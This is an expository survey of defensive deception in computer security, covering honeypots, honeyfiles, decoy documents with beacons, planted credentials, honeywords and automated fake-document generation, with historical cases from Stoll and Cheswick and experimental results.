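# Defensive deception in computer security: honeypots, decoy files, honeywords and their use in machine learning

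## Controlling what an intruder learns

Defensive deception protects a computer system by giving an attacker false or booby-trapped material, either in place of the real material or mixed in with it. The false item, called a decoy, may be a machine, a file, a password or an answer from a machine learning model. Most other security measures aim to keep attackers out. Firewalls block their connections, passwords stop them at login, and software updates close the flaws they would exploit. Deception is for when those measures have failed. If an intruder is already inside the network or has a copy of the password file, the defender can still decide what the intruder finds and how much of it is true.

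Defensive deception goes back at least to the 1980s, when Clifford Stoll filled a user account with fake documents to keep an intruder busy while he traced the connection. *Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses* (Almeshekah and Spafford, 2014) follows J. J. Yuill's 2006 definition of computer deception as planned actions that mislead attackers and thereby cause them to do, or not do, something that helps the defence. A false belief alone does not meet this definition. Almeshekah and Spafford add confusion as a separate goal. An attacker who cannot tell the truth from several plausible falsehoods may do as little harm as one who believes something false.

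A system that responds truthfully reveals a lot to attackers. When an attacker tries an exploit against a repaired flaw and is refused immediately, they learn that the flaw is closed and move on to the next one on their list, while the defender learns almost nothing. Unlike ordinary controls, which respond to what attackers do, deception works on what they perceive. Much of its appeal is that the defender can learn about the attacker while revealing little in return.

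Researchers define the field differently. In *Deception techniques in computer security*, Han, Kheir and Balzarotti (2018) found a general lack of understanding of deception techniques and no clear way to measure their effectiveness. Their survey covers only techniques that secure a real system by deceiving an attacker who is interacting with it. This excludes the standalone honeypot, a computer with no legitimate users that a defender sets up to watch whoever breaks in. It also excludes moving-target defence, which changes such things as memory layouts and network addresses so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. In *Fool's Gold*, an August 2026 paper from Microsoft Azure about language models, Mark Russinovich defines deception more broadly, as protecting a system by corrupting what an attack yields. This definition includes honeypots, decoy files and false passwords.

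### What deception can buy

A defender may want any of four things from a decoy.

One use of deception is to detect intruders. Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford suggested in 1994 that users of Tripwire, a program that checks files for tampering, should plant files with interesting names that no ordinary user had reason to open, so that any access would set off an alarm. Such an alarm is more reliable than most because honest users should almost never trigger it. They do sometimes open decoys by accident, though, so vendors have overstated the case by marketing deception products as intrusion detection with no false positives.

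Deception can also delay an intruder, which gives the defender time to decide what to do. A tarpit is a program that answers connection attempts to unused network addresses and then holds each connection open, so that an automated scan stalls on machines that do not exist. Delay is not guaranteed, however. Alford and Applebaum (2021), in *Towards Causal Models for Adversary Distractions*, found that decoys could slow an automated attacker's decisions, but how much depended greatly on the kind of object used. They warn that decoys good enough to fool people may not be the right ones for slowing software.

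Deception can also help the defender learn about the attacker. In the early 1990s Bill Cheswick kept an intruder occupied by answering his commands in real time with fabricated responses, and studied him in the meantime. Cheswick would have learned very little about the intruder's methods or aims if the system had cut the connection.

Deception can also reduce the value of what an attacker steals. With ordinary encryption, a wrong key generally produces gibberish, so a thief who is guessing passwords knows when a guess is right. *Honey Encryption* (Juels and Ristenpart) describes a scheme in which many wrong keys produce plausible but false messages. *A Bodyguard of Lies* (Juels, 2014) applies this to a stolen password vault, a file that holds all of one person's passwords under a single master password. Every guess at the master password opens a believable vault, so the thief can identify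 the real one only by trying its passwords on live websites, where a failed login may reveal the theft.

A single operation can bring several of these benefits. Han and colleagues recount that during the 2017 French presidential campaign, Emmanuel Macron's digital team created fake accounts full of fake documents and let phishing attackers capture them. The false material slowed the attackers and left them unsure what they had. In their hurry, they also altered some of the documents they later leaked, leaving traces in the files that gave information about who they were.

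Researchers have put most of their effort into detection. Of the 52 techniques that Han and colleagues tabulate, 33 are mainly meant to detect attacks, 11 to limit the damage of an attack already under way, and 8 to confuse or divert attackers beforehand. This emphasis matters because the goals differ in how long the deception must last. An alarm is useful even if the intruder realises what happened a minute later, but stolen data stays worthless only while the thief cannot tell the true from the false, and the thief may have years to try.

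### Two conditions

Russinovich reviews the tradition from Stoll onwards and finds two recurring requirements: "indistinguishability at the attacker's observation budget, and value that survives disclosure." Attackers must be unable to tell the false from the real in the number of observations they can make, and the defence must remain useful after they learn of it. This pairing comes from a short background passage in a paper on another subject and is not an established standard for evaluating work in the field.

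Earlier authors had stated parts of Russinovich's two conditions. Juels wrote that decoys need indistinguishability and secrecy, where secrecy means that the attacker must not learn which item is real. Almeshekah and Spafford asked for deceptive behaviour that a user cannot tell from normal behaviour even after previous dealings with the system, which comes close to both conditions. Others listed more properties. Yuill and colleagues included plausibility and verifiability, and Brian Bowen and colleagues listed seven properties, including believability, enticement and conspicuousness. Han and colleagues remark that most of these are hard to formalise and measure. Russinovich's conditions are easier to work with because each suggests an experiment.

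### Indistinguishability and the observation budget

Suppose that a defender hides one real item among *n* − 1 decoys. An attacker who picks blindly finds the real one with probability 1/*n*. If the best available method of picking succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker's advantage over chance is

*p* − 1/*n*

and the decoys are indistinguishable to the extent that this number is close to zero. With twenty items, blind guessing succeeds 5% of the time, so an attacker who is right 30% of the time has an advantage of 25 percentage points. When the task is to judge a single item that is equally likely to be real or false, the baseline is one half. Research on false passwords has its own measure of *p*, called flatness.

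The attacker's advantage comes from differences between the processes that produce real items and decoys. According to Juels, an attacker who knows both processes does best by picking the item with the highest ratio of its probability under the real process to its probability under the decoy process. If people often choose the names of football clubs as passwords, and the program that makes the decoys never does, a club's name in the list is almost certainly the real password. Decoys therefore have to occur with roughly the same frequencies as real items, as well as look natural individually.

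Some kinds of data are easier to fake than others. Credit card numbers and cryptographic keys follow known mathematical rules, so good fakes are relatively easy to make. Passwords are harder because people choose them, although leaked collections show what people choose. In 2014 Juels called generating convincing fake prose, such as documents and emails, intractable, but he also saw that a defender could avoid the problem by giving the attacker less to judge. For instance, a decoy document needs a plausible name and location, but its contents hardly matter because opening the file sets off the alarm. The difficulty of generating prose has since largely gone, and in Russinovich's work a language model writes its own fluent falsehoods.

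Some decoys have proved hard to detect in tests. Bowen and colleagues asked fifteen people, including security professionals, to pick out decoy network traffic from real traffic. Han and colleagues report that even the most skilled of them identified 49.9% of the decoys on average, about the rate expected from guessing. In a test of tarpits, an automated detector recognised only 2.8% of the false machines. Neither result is strong evidence about a determined attacker. The first comes from a small group inspecting traffic by hand. In the second, the designer had tuned the tarpits to evade that particular detector, and an attacker could write a new one.

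Any such figure also depends on the observation budget, which is the number of observations, queries, samples or guesses an attacker can make before having to act. Small differences that are useless to an attacker in one observation can become decisive over many. Someone trying stolen passwords on a live website may get about five attempts before the site locks the account, and if the list includes false passwords, a single wrong choice can raise the alarm. Someone who has downloaded a language model and runs it privately can repeat the same question unnoticed, limited only by time and electricity. Russinovich accordingly tests attackers who draw up to 64 answers to one question and compare them element by element.

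How convincing a decoy must be depends partly on how closely an attacker can examine it. An attacker with a million stolen files to sort cannot read each one carefully, and Juels argues that decoys then need only defeat a computer's classification. The same decoys might fail at once against an expert with a single folder to examine. Outside information also matters. Russinovich distinguishes attackers who have no verified facts, those who can check a candidate answer, and those who have another source of correct answers. His main claims do not extend to attackers who can get the true answers independently, and it is hard to see how any decoy could mislead them for long.

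### Three levels of disclosure

Attackers can know different things about a deception. They may know only that deception might be in use somewhere, they may know the method, down to the program that generates the decoys, or they may know which particular items are false. A defence can work against attackers with one kind of knowledge and fail against those with another, so a claim that a decoy "works even when attackers know about it" means little unless it specifies what they know.

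Intruders' general awareness that decoys exist need not hurt the defender and may help. Neil Rowe and colleagues proposed making ordinary but critical computers look like honeypots, so that intruders who had heard of honeypots and feared observation would leave. An equally suspicious attacker might instead examine every machine carefully, which would slow the attack but also make the decoys easier to find.

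Cryptographers have long planned for an enemy who knows the method. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that security should rest on the key alone, so that an enemy could steal a cipher system without causing its owner trouble. Practitioners often shorten this to "no security through obscurity". Almeshekah and Spafford consider it a misreading to conclude that this rules out all deception. Juels applies the principle directly to deception, holding that the defender must keep secret which items are real and which are false, but can let it be known that false items exist.

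Almeshekah and Spafford illustrate the difference with a program that requests a network port it is not allowed to use. A naive defence always assigns the same port, reserved for trapping intruders. Once an attacker learns this, the port no longer works as a trap and instead reveals that the defender is watching. A better defence responds exactly as it would to a permitted request, then secretly monitors the port or confines the program. Knowing how this works does not help the attacker much, since nothing in the response marks it as a trap.

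The clearest example involves passwords, which a well-designed login system stores only as hashes. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. At each login, the system hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file of hashes can still recover many passwords by hashing likely guesses until one matches, although adding a salt, a value that differs for each user, to the calculation forces the thief to attack each account separately.

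In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing the hashes of several false passwords beside the hash of the real one, so that a thief who cracks them all must still guess which password is real. The thief may know every detail of how the scheme works, but does not know the real password's position in the list, which is stored on a separate server.

A thief who also obtains the positions can tell the real passwords from the false ones. Juels and Rivest made it a design principle that the loss of that server's database should at worst return security to its level before the false passwords were added. The thief would still have to crack the hashes of the real passwords.

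Many other decoys, such as planted files and fake machines, are easy to avoid once an attacker knows what and where they are. Han and colleagues contrast them with other kinds of detection, which may still work when attackers know about them. The obvious remedy is to keep replacing the decoys, but Han and colleagues found only one published system that did so, a 2013 design by Ben Whitham that retired false files at random and created new ones. They concluded that nobody knew how often decoys need replacing or how much protection a defender loses by leaving them in place.

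Full disclosure can even leave a defender worse off. Almeshekah and Spafford warn that an attacker who recognises a decoy may pretend to be fooled and use it to feed the defender false information. Security practitioners also told them that some attackers turn aggressive when they discover the deception. They advise adding deception to a comprehensive defence and never relying on it as the primary one.

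## Fabricated documents and the first honeypots

In August 1986 the accounting program at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory (LBL), a Californian research institute that did no classified work, failed to balance its books. Someone had added a user account with no billing address. In *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, Stoll (1988) describes how he and his colleagues removed the account but found that the intruder was still there, with a system manager's privileges. They let him stay while they traced him, which took nearly a year instead of the short time they had expected.

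### The SDI files

The intruder used LBL mainly to reach military computers. Over ten months the laboratory watched him attack about 450 machines and get into more than 30. Stoll's group attached printers and personal computers to the incoming lines to record every keystroke. These monitors were separate from the LBL machine, so even an intruder with full control of it could not see them. He read the staff's email for signs that anyone had noticed him, so the staff discussed him by telephone and left a few false messages to reassure him. When he seemed to be copying something sensitive, they could add noise to the line that looked like a network fault.

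Tracing him was slow because he seldom stayed connected for more than a few minutes. Tymnet, the commercial data network that carried his traffic, could supply a calling address within seconds. Those addresses led to universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe and to a public dial-up modem in another German city. The last stretch of the connection was an ordinary telephone call, and German exchanges still used mechanical switches that a technician had to trace by hand during the call. When sessions were short, technicians could trace him to the city but never to an individual telephone.

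Stoll needed something that would keep the intruder reading. The printouts showed that the man searched every system he entered for words such as "nuclear", "norad" and "sdi", short for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. The trap was his girlfriend's idea, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*. Stoll invented a computer network named SDInet and filled an obscure LBL computer with fictitious memos, full of government jargon, about how computers would support SDI research. The files included a mailing list and form letters that offered further documents by post from a fictitious secretary, named Barbara Sherwin in *The Cuckoo's Egg*, Stoll's 1989 book about the case.

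Stoll set the permissions so that only the files' owner and the system manager could read them, and added an alarm to report anyone who did. The owner was imaginary and the system manager knew about the plan, so an alarm almost certainly meant an intruder with stolen privileges.

The intruder found the files while searching the machine and spent more than an hour on them, or two hours according to the newspaper. That gave the technicians enough time to complete the trace, which ended in Hanover. About three months later, a man in Pittsburgh wrote to the secretary, asking to join the mailing list and requesting certain "classified information". Nobody outside the laboratory could have known of her except through the files, so what the intruder read in Germany must have reached a contact in the United States. Stoll concluded that he was watching attempted espionage.

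This was a fairly easy test of indistinguishability, because only one reader had to believe the documents for an hour or two, and he could not check them against LBL's real contracts. The secret also did not have to last for the trace to succeed. Once the technicians had the telephone number, the intruder could have learned everything about SDInet without undoing their work. The letter did depend on the fiction holding for a few more months, but it was a bonus that Stoll did not need. He published the whole method in 1988, and by then he worried that other intruders would read it and learn how to avoid such traces.

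Stoll described the technique as "little more than catching flies with honey" and thought it easy to extend. A site could offer several kinds of bait, such as games, financial data or military news, and sort its intruders by what they opened. He also warned against using the technique indiscriminately. LBL had left a machine open while a stranger used it to attack other people's computers, and Stoll wondered whether that made the laboratory a party to the attacks.

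### Answering an intruder by hand

Stoll had put false documents on a real computer. Bill Cheswick, who helped run the gateway between AT&T's research network and the internet, tried to fake the computer as well. Old versions of the mail program sendmail had a debugging feature that let a stranger run commands with full privileges. AT&T's mailer lacked this flaw, but Cheswick had added a few lines of code that imitated it and mailed him whatever the stranger typed. In January 1991 someone used it to ask for the password file, and Cheswick sent a bogus one (Cheswick, 1994, *An Evening with Berferd*). Five days later an administrator in France wrote that he had found the bogus file in a broken-into account on his own machine, so it had exposed a break-in that Cheswick had not known about.

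That evening the intruder, whom Cheswick nicknamed Berferd, came back and tried to add an account for himself. Cheswick wanted to keep him connected without letting him in, so he posed as the computer and typed its replies himself. The replies had to be consistent, so he kept a list of invented facts about the computer, which he called decisions. He decided that the gateway was badly run. Because he typed far more slowly than a computer responds, he also decided that it was terribly slow, which explained why a change to the password file took ten minutes. Another decision was that the login program was not in its usual place, which explained why the new account never worked.

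The list soon proved inconsistent. The missing program contradicted the password file that Berferd already had. When he asked for a configuration file that Cheswick did not want to forge, Cheswick decided that the machine behaved unpredictably. Cheswick later broke his own rule against sending error messages. Berferd noticed some details, but he never concluded that a person was answering him. A mailing fault had put a stray space into the lines of the false password file, and he put a space into his own entries, though on the wrong side of the colon. Just before two in the morning, he sent the command that erases every file on the machine. Cheswick staged a disk crash the next day to cover for the command's failure.

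Cheswick said he wanted to make Berferd spend more time on the problem than he did himself. The method was poor by that measure, since it worked only while Cheswick was awake and at a terminal. During one conference he could answer only about twice a day.

Cheswick next built a place where the intruder could be left alone, which he called the Jail. It used a Unix command that makes one directory look like the entire file system to whoever is inside. His colleagues stocked it with believable files, some silly and some tempting, and removed the programs that would have shown what else was running on the machine. One log recorded what the intruder typed and another recorded what he saw. The local experts told Cheswick that escape would be very difficult but not impossible, and that an attentive visitor could tell he was in a Jail. The builders did not find it very convincing, but Berferd treated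 its oddities as part of the gateway's general strangeness.

The mail that Berferd's group exchanged is better evidence that the deception worked than his behaviour in the Jail. A researcher in the Netherlands collected some of the messages the Dutch group sent after the *New York Times* reported on it in April 1991. They showed that the members believed AT&T's machine had really crashed, and one was puzzled that the newspaper had left it off the list of damaged computers. Still, this was one hurried intruder and his friends, and Cheswick admits that there were errors that could have alerted someone more attentive.

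On 1 May Berferd used the Jail to probe about a hundred other organisations. He broke into none of them, and those that complained asked Cheswick to keep the Jail open once he explained that he was logging everything. AT&T's management, which had never supported the arrangement, had Cheswick shut the Jail two days later because of the probes.

Only three of those hundred-odd sites had noticed the probes and got in touch. Stoll had found a similar response at LBL. The intruder there made hundreds of login attempts, and five sites contacted the laboratory about them, a rate Stoll put at 1 to 2 percent. Most victims had no working way to tell an attacker's connection from anyone else's.

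### From improvisation to ready-made tools

Few organisations could spare someone to do what Cheswick did. In March 1998 Fred Cohen (1998), in *Fred Cohen's The Deception ToolKit (fwd)*, announced a free program that automated a simple version of his work. It made a computer appear to have many well-known security flaws. For each service, a script supplied the replies that a vulnerable machine would give. An attacker who tried an old sendmail trick might receive a password file and waste days trying to crack it, while the program recorded everything he typed. The toolkit could run on a machine that was also in normal use. According to the set-up notes for the *Deception Toolkit*, the administrator listed the addresses allowed to use a service, and the script answered connections from any other address.

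Attackers could download the scripts like anyone else. The notes therefore urged each site to write its own variations and share them, so that nobody could learn to recognise a standard set of replies.

Cohen also tried to make disclosure useful to the defender. The *Deception Toolkit* reserved one network port (507 in the first announcement, 365 on the toolkit's later home page) solely to notify anyone who connected that the machine was using deception. Attackers who wanted to avoid traps would check that port first and go elsewhere. In time, Cohen reasoned, a site could run the notice without any deceptions and still turn many of them away. Other sites would run the deceptions without the notice, to catch attackers who had learned to check.

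The scheme has a weakness he did not discuss. If enough sites bluff, attackers lose their reason to heed the notice, and it stops protecting the sites that display it. His claims for the toolkit as a whole were forecasts too. He expected attackers to need 100 times the effort if many people adopted it, but gave no measurements.

The scripts could only imitate flaws that somebody already understood. The Honeynet Project, a volunteer group that Lance Spitzner and other security specialists started in 1999, wanted to study methods that nobody had yet described. It put complete, ordinary computers with no users on a separate network and waited for intruders. The group's main contribution was the engineering around the machines, which addressed the problem that had closed Cheswick's Jail. All traffic passed through a gateway that let attackers in freely but limited what they could send out. Early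 versions capped the number of outgoing connections. Later ones could also alter an outgoing attack slightly so that it reached its target but failed.

Recording intruders had also become harder by 2000, because many encrypted their connections and their typing could no longer be read from the line, as Stoll and Cheswick had done. The Honeynet Project responded by hiding a recorder inside the operating system, where the commands appear in readable form. Stoll had avoided this at LBL because an intruder who controls a machine may find a monitor running on it.

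Niels Provos took the opposite approach with Honeyd, a program he released in 2002. One computer running Honeyd can answer for thousands of unused network addresses, making each look like a separate machine. Attackers often identify a machine's operating system by sending it unusual packets and comparing its replies with a catalogue of known systems. Honeyd reads the catalogue used by the popular scanner Nmap and composes matching replies, so that a false address passes for a Windows server or a network router, for example. Scripts handle any further exchange. Honeyd's main addition was scale, which matters because an attacker who scans a mostly false network will probably contact a false address early on. However, its disguise was designed for Nmap's tests, and other ways of recognising honeypots soon appeared.

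Also in 2002, in his book *Honeypots: Tracking Hackers*, Spitzner defined a honeypot as a security resource whose value lies in being probed, attacked or compromised. The definition specifies a honeypot's purpose but not its technique, so it covers both Honeyd's imitations and the Honeynet Project's real machines. Because Spitzner wrote "resource" rather than "computer", it also covers Stoll's SDI files. It does not cover LBL's computer, because scientists used it for their work.

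### Levels of interaction

Practitioners usually sort honeypots by how much an intruder can do inside them.

| Level | What the intruder meets | What the defender records | Risk if the intruder takes it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Scripts that imitate a few services, with no operating system behind them | Addresses, times, attempted passwords, the opening moves of an attack | Small: a foothold requires a flaw in the imitating program |
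| Medium | A fuller imitation, such as a command line with a false file system, or a walled-off part of a real machine | Commands, and any programs the intruder brings along | Moderate: the intruder may get past the wall |
| High | A complete operating system | The whole intrusion, including methods new to the defender | Large: the intruder controls a working computer and can attack others from it |

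The Deception Toolkit and Honeyd belong in the first row, and the Honeynet Project's machines belong in the last. Cheswick's Jail fits best in the middle row, though the boundaries between rows are not strict.

Low- and high-interaction honeypots suit different purposes. If an attacker tries a new method of breaking into a mail server, a low-interaction honeypot has no script for it and returns an error or nothing, so the defender gets only the attacker's address and the first message of the attack. A high-interaction honeypot runs a real mail server, so the attack succeeds and the defender can watch what the attacker does next. The first message is enough for a defender who only wants to know that an intruder is exploring the office network, and it comes without the effort of watching a live break-in. Cheswick had advised sites that wanted to monitor intruders to prepare their tools in advance,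 which for a high-interaction honeypot includes deciding who will shut it down.

The level of interaction also affects how much an intruder can examine. He can look around a high-interaction honeypot for days, though most of what he examines is genuine, while a low-interaction honeypot gives him much less to examine, and all of it is false.

### Why a machine without users gives few false alarms

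An ordinary intrusion detector has to pick out hostile connections from a great mass of innocent ones. Let *b* be the share of connections that are hostile, *d* the chance that the detector raises an alarm on a hostile one, and *f* the chance that it raises an alarm on an innocent one. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In a hypothetical but plausible case, a company network has a million connections a day, of which 100 are hostile. A detector catches 90% of the hostile connections and wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent ones. It raises 90 genuine alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly 8% of its alarms are genuine. The detector is quite accurate, but most of its alarms are false because innocent connections outnumber hostile ones by about 10,000 to one.

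A honeypot raises an alarm on every connection, so *d* and *f* both equal 1 and the formula reduces to *b*, the hostile share of the connections it receives. That share is high because a honeypot has no legitimate users. Suppose the honeypot on this network receives twelve connections in a day, nine from an intruder and three from a colleague who mistyped an address or an inventory program that checks every machine. Then 75% of its alarms are genuine, and someone can quickly check the other three. To do as well, the ordinary detector would have to raise a false alarm on no more than one innocent connection in about 33,000.

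The usefulness of the alarms also depends on where the honeypot is placed. Automated scans constantly hit a honeypot that faces the open internet, so alarms about them are accurate but of little use to the defender. The same honeypot on an internal network, where strangers should not be, produces alarms that people act on.

The honeypot in this example recorded nine hostile connections and missed the other 91. It detects only intruders who connect to it, so its value as an alarm depends on how many addresses they try. If 5 of the 250 addresses on a network are honeypots, an intruder who tries 100 addresses at random has about a 92% chance of hitting at least one honeypot, but one who tries only 10 has about a 19% chance. An intruder who already has a stolen password and knows which server he wants may try just that one, which is why defenders also plant false files on the real servers.

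## Decoy files, decoy documents and planted credentials

A decoy file on a real server lacks the honeypot's main advantage, because staff and ordinary programs also come across it. A nightly backup that opened one decoy would cause 365 false alarms a year, while a genuine intrusion might cause one or none. The designer therefore has to make a decoy that fools intruders but not staff.

### Honeyfiles

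Stoll set up the alarm on his SDI files by hand for a single case. Yuill, Zappe and colleagues (2004), in *Honeyfiles*, offered such alarms to every user of a shared file server. A user can register any file in their own space, and the system stores the file's name, the user's identity and an email address. The server monitors every file access. When someone opens a registered file, the server logs the event and emails the owner the file's name and the network address of the computer that opened it. Ideally, another service forwards the message to the owner's phone, in case the intruder also controls the owner's email.

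Because the alarm runs on the server, an intruder who has taken over a workstation cannot find it there or switch it off. The alarm also works no matter how the intruder got in, whether through a stolen password, an unknown software flaw or a folder someone opened to everybody by mistake.

Yuill and colleagues matched the names of honeyfiles to the ways intruders search. A file called passwords.txt attracts someone who is browsing or searching for that word. A file with a dull name, such as sysrun1.dll, blends in with the files around it and catches someone who copies whole directories. A file that is supposedly in daily use looks wrong if nobody has changed it for a year, so they proposed that the system refresh the dates automatically.

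Backup programs and the system administrator need to open honeyfiles without setting off alarms, so the system has to exempt those programs and the administrator's account. Presumably an intruder who takes over an exempt account can also open the files without setting off an alarm. An intruder can also record the owner's keystrokes, learn which files the owner uses, and open only those. Honeyfiles work poorly in shared folders because everyone who uses the folder has to know which files are decoys.

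The group tested a prototype on a network of honeypots stocked with error reports and manuals for a mainframe computer. Three students with security skills broke in, and each opened at least one honeyfile. None of them found the files interesting or searched them carefully, so the group suggested placing honeyfiles near the top of the directory tree, where a search begins. Yuill (2006), in *Defensive Computer-Security Deception Operations*, called the prototype an effective means of detecting intrusions. A trial with three students is weak evidence for that, and it had no ordinary users, so it could not measure how often staff would set off the alarm.

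### Seven properties of a decoy document

*Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) addresses attacks by insiders, meaning employees or people logged in as them. Insiders are harder to deceive because they may know the files well and may have heard that some are false. The group built the Decoy Document Distributor (D3), a website that generates false tax forms, receipts and emails for users to place among their own files, and used seven properties to guide the design.

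| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Believable | An attacker shown the decoy and a real document picks the real one only half the time |
| Enticing | The attacker is as likely to choose the decoy as a document they actually want |
| Conspicuous | The attacker needs few actions, such as opening folders or searching, to see it |
| Detectable | Opening or using it raises an alarm, ideally every time |
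| Variable | Knowing many earlier decoys does not help the attacker recognise the next one |
| Non-interfering | Staff reach their real documents as reliably as before |
| Differentiable | The legitimate user can always tell it from a real document |

The authors stated believability as an experiment, borrowing from the definition of perfect secrecy in cryptography. A tester takes one decoy and one randomly chosen real document and gives both to an attacker, who tries to pick the real one. The experiment outputs 1 if the attacker is right and 0 otherwise. A perfect decoy satisfies

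Pr[output = 1] = 1/2

so the attacker's advantage over chance is zero. The attacker may use only what is in the two documents, which makes this an easier test than many decoys would face in practice. A real insider could look up the person named in a tax form or ask a colleague about them.

The test for variability is the same experiment, but the attacker already has a collection of known decoys. If a hundred decoys contain the same sentence, the attacker can find them all by searching for it. Bowen and colleagues wanted their decoys to remain effective against someone who knows the method, as Kerckhoffs required of ciphers. They acknowledged that doing this against a privileged insider was an open problem.

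The most enticing name for a decoy is often not a believable one. The group's decoys included files called "stolen passwords" and "credit card", and a wary intruder might wonder why anyone would label a file that way. An ordinary-looking receipt is more believable but gives an intruder little reason to open it. The group leaned towards enticement, since opening the file is enough to raise the alarm.

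A decoy file on the desktop is conspicuous, but its owner also sees it every day and has more chances to open it by mistake. Placing it deep in the directory tree makes such mistakes less likely, but an intruder who explores as little as Yuill's students did might never find it.

Believability and differentiability conflict most directly, because the owner and the attacker see the same file. To recognize a decoy, the owner has to know something the attacker does not. Yuill and colleagues suggested a name that seems odd only to its owner, such as complete-passwords.txt for someone who has no partial list of passwords. This relies on one person's memory, so it does not work for a whole department. Other researchers have translated decoys into a language the business does not use, leaving company names in the original as bait. Staff see at once that the document is false, while a thief may have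 to take it away to translate it. However, an insider who knows about the practice can spot these decoys as easily as any other employee.

### Following a stolen document

A file server cannot detect what happens to a document on a thief's own computer, so D3's documents carried beacons, hidden instructions that contact a monitoring server when someone opens the file. A Word document requested an image from the server, and a PDF ran a short program to contact it. The request contained a code that identified the document and revealed the network address of the computer that opened it.

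Bowen and colleagues sent beacon documents to volunteers to test their reliability. The PDF beacon worked all 11 times someone opened it in Adobe's reader and failed both times someone used another program. The Word beacon failed in Google Docs and OpenOffice. A thief could also block a beacon's signal by disconnecting the computer before opening the document. An attacker who examines a file for hidden code before opening it may find the beacon and recognize the decoy. To make the code harder to detect, Bowen and colleagues proposed making it statistically similar to the data around it.

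A false credential needs no hidden code, because the service that accepts it can raise the alarm when someone uses it. It is a kind of honeytoken, which Lance Spitzner defined as "a honeypot that is not a computer". An early example, in an article on Symantec's website, is a made-up number in a database, with a rule that raises an alarm whenever the number crosses the network. Encrypted traffic would hide the number from such a rule, but a false login still works as a trap even if nobody notices the theft.

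D3 planted credentials for Gmail accounts. The operators set up an account that nobody needed, and D3 wrote its username and password into a decoy document, such as an email that appeared to record someone's login details. A user then stored the document among real files. A script repeatedly logged in to the account and read Gmail's list of the last five accesses, with their times and network addresses. Only the script's own address should have appeared there. If a thief tried the password, a second address appeared and triggered an alert that included the address and the time. Each credential belonged to a particular decoy, so the alert also showed which document the thief had read. If the thief changed the password, the script could no longer log in, and that also raised an alarm.

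To test the decoys, the group filled honeypots with real personal files under changed names, added D3 documents, and posted the machines' login details on web forums, posing as a careless novice. Twenty visitors came in the first week. Almost all of them opened decoys among their first few files, and five set off alarms by using or changing stolen credentials. The detection rate for thieves may be higher than five in twenty, because an unknown share of the visitors were only curious and would never have used someone else's password. The visitors were not insiders, however, and the group said it had no good way yet to test the system on employees who turn against their employer.

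### Making stolen documents less valuable

A planted login is useless against a thief who wants only an engine design and never tries the password. A defender can instead surround the real document with false versions. In February 2003, a mailing-list contributor who signed as Frank called this a "deception pool" and imagined a folder of 99,999 research results in which only number 77,453 was real.

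Nobody could write that many convincing fakes by hand. Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues (2019) automated the work for technical documents in *FORGE*. Their system represented each document as a network of linked concepts, used the network to choose which concepts to replace, and took substitutes from an ontology, a structured catalogue of a field's terms and how they relate. They reported that a panel of 20 people found the fakes highly believable.

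Many fields have no good ontology, and FORGE chose the concepts to replace before checking whether good substitutes existed. *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft* (Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues, 2021) addressed both problems with a successor called WE-FORGE. It uses thousands of patents in the same field to learn an embedding for each word, which is a list of numbers calculated so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. It then sorts the words into 1,000 clusters and can replace any word with another from the same cluster.

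Next the system scores each noun's importance to the document it has to protect. The score *ξ* is the number of times the noun appears in the document multiplied by the logarithm of *N*/*m*, where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *m* is the number that contain the noun. A noun scores highly if it is frequent in the document but rare in the rest of the collection. In the experiments the system ranked the nouns in 20 groups and altered only those in groups 14 to 19, because changing less important nouns would leave the design intact and changing the most important ones would make the fake easier to spot.

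The system then chooses the replacements that minimise

Σ dist(*c*, *c′*) · *ξ*(*c*) − *λD*

The sum covers every replacement of a concept *c* by a substitute *c′* in every fake, and dist is the distance between their embeddings. A small sum keeps the changes subtle. *D* counts how often one fake alters a concept that another leaves alone, and *λ* sets the weight given to this variety. Minimising the sum alone would mean changing nothing, so the system also requires a minimum number of replacements and a minimum total distance in each fake, to make the fake likely to be technically wrong. A faster variant chooses only the concepts this way and draws the substitutes at random from their clusters.

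Readers in the experiments saw the original among 12 fakes and picked the three versions they thought most likely to be real. Han, Molinaro and colleagues ran a similar test with nine fakes per original (*Generating Fake Documents using Probabilistic Logic Graphs*).

| Fakes and readers | Original picked first | By chance | Original in top three | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WE-FORGE, computer science patents, crowd workers | 23% | 8% | 44% | 23% |
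| WE-FORGE, computer science patents, graduate students in the field | 31% | 8% | 52% | 23% |
| FORGE and WE-FORGE, chemistry patents, crowd workers | about 12% | 8% | 34% | 23% |
| Logic graphs, computer science patents, computer scientists | 4% | 10% | 16% | 30% |

Abdibayev and colleagues concluded that their fakes deceive adversaries, but the fakes were far from indistinguishable from the originals. Graduate students found the original four times as often as they would have by guessing. They spent about 20 minutes on each set of 13 documents, and a company that had stolen a valuable design could spend weeks. Still, the students were wrong two times in three, and a thief with that error rate would have poor grounds for investing in a factory to make the chosen design.

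A thief may learn more by comparing the versions than by reading each one closely. Every fake is an edited copy of the same original, so two fakes tend to differ from each other more than either differs from the original. If two of four fakes alter a particular word, the true word still appears in three of the five versions, and a thief can recover it by majority vote without knowing which document is real. WE-FORGE's experimental settings required changes to each selected concept in at least two fakes, and its variety term favours an even split. The readers' scores do not measure how well the fakes would withstand a program that made this comparison.

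Han, Molinaro and colleagues planned for a thief who measures the distances between all versions and looks for the one in the middle. Their method tries to make every pair of versions about equally different. It also alters flowcharts, equations and tables along with the text, because a term that changes in a paragraph but not in the diagram beside it exposes the fake. They represent each part as a graph with labelled points and apply rules that exclude nonsense, such as a decision box with no exit.

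Their readers did worse than chance. The authors suspected that the readers relied on the same misleading cues. A thief who knew this could discard a typical reader's three favourites and choose among the other seven, but would find the original only 12% of the time, compared with 10% by random guessing. The experiment used fakes from the three settings that had deceived people best in an earlier round. With ten readers and ten patents, it was too small to settle the matter. Later, in *A Psycholinguistics-Inspired Method to Counter IP Theft using Fake Documents*, Denisenko, Zhang and colleagues built fakes using surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context.

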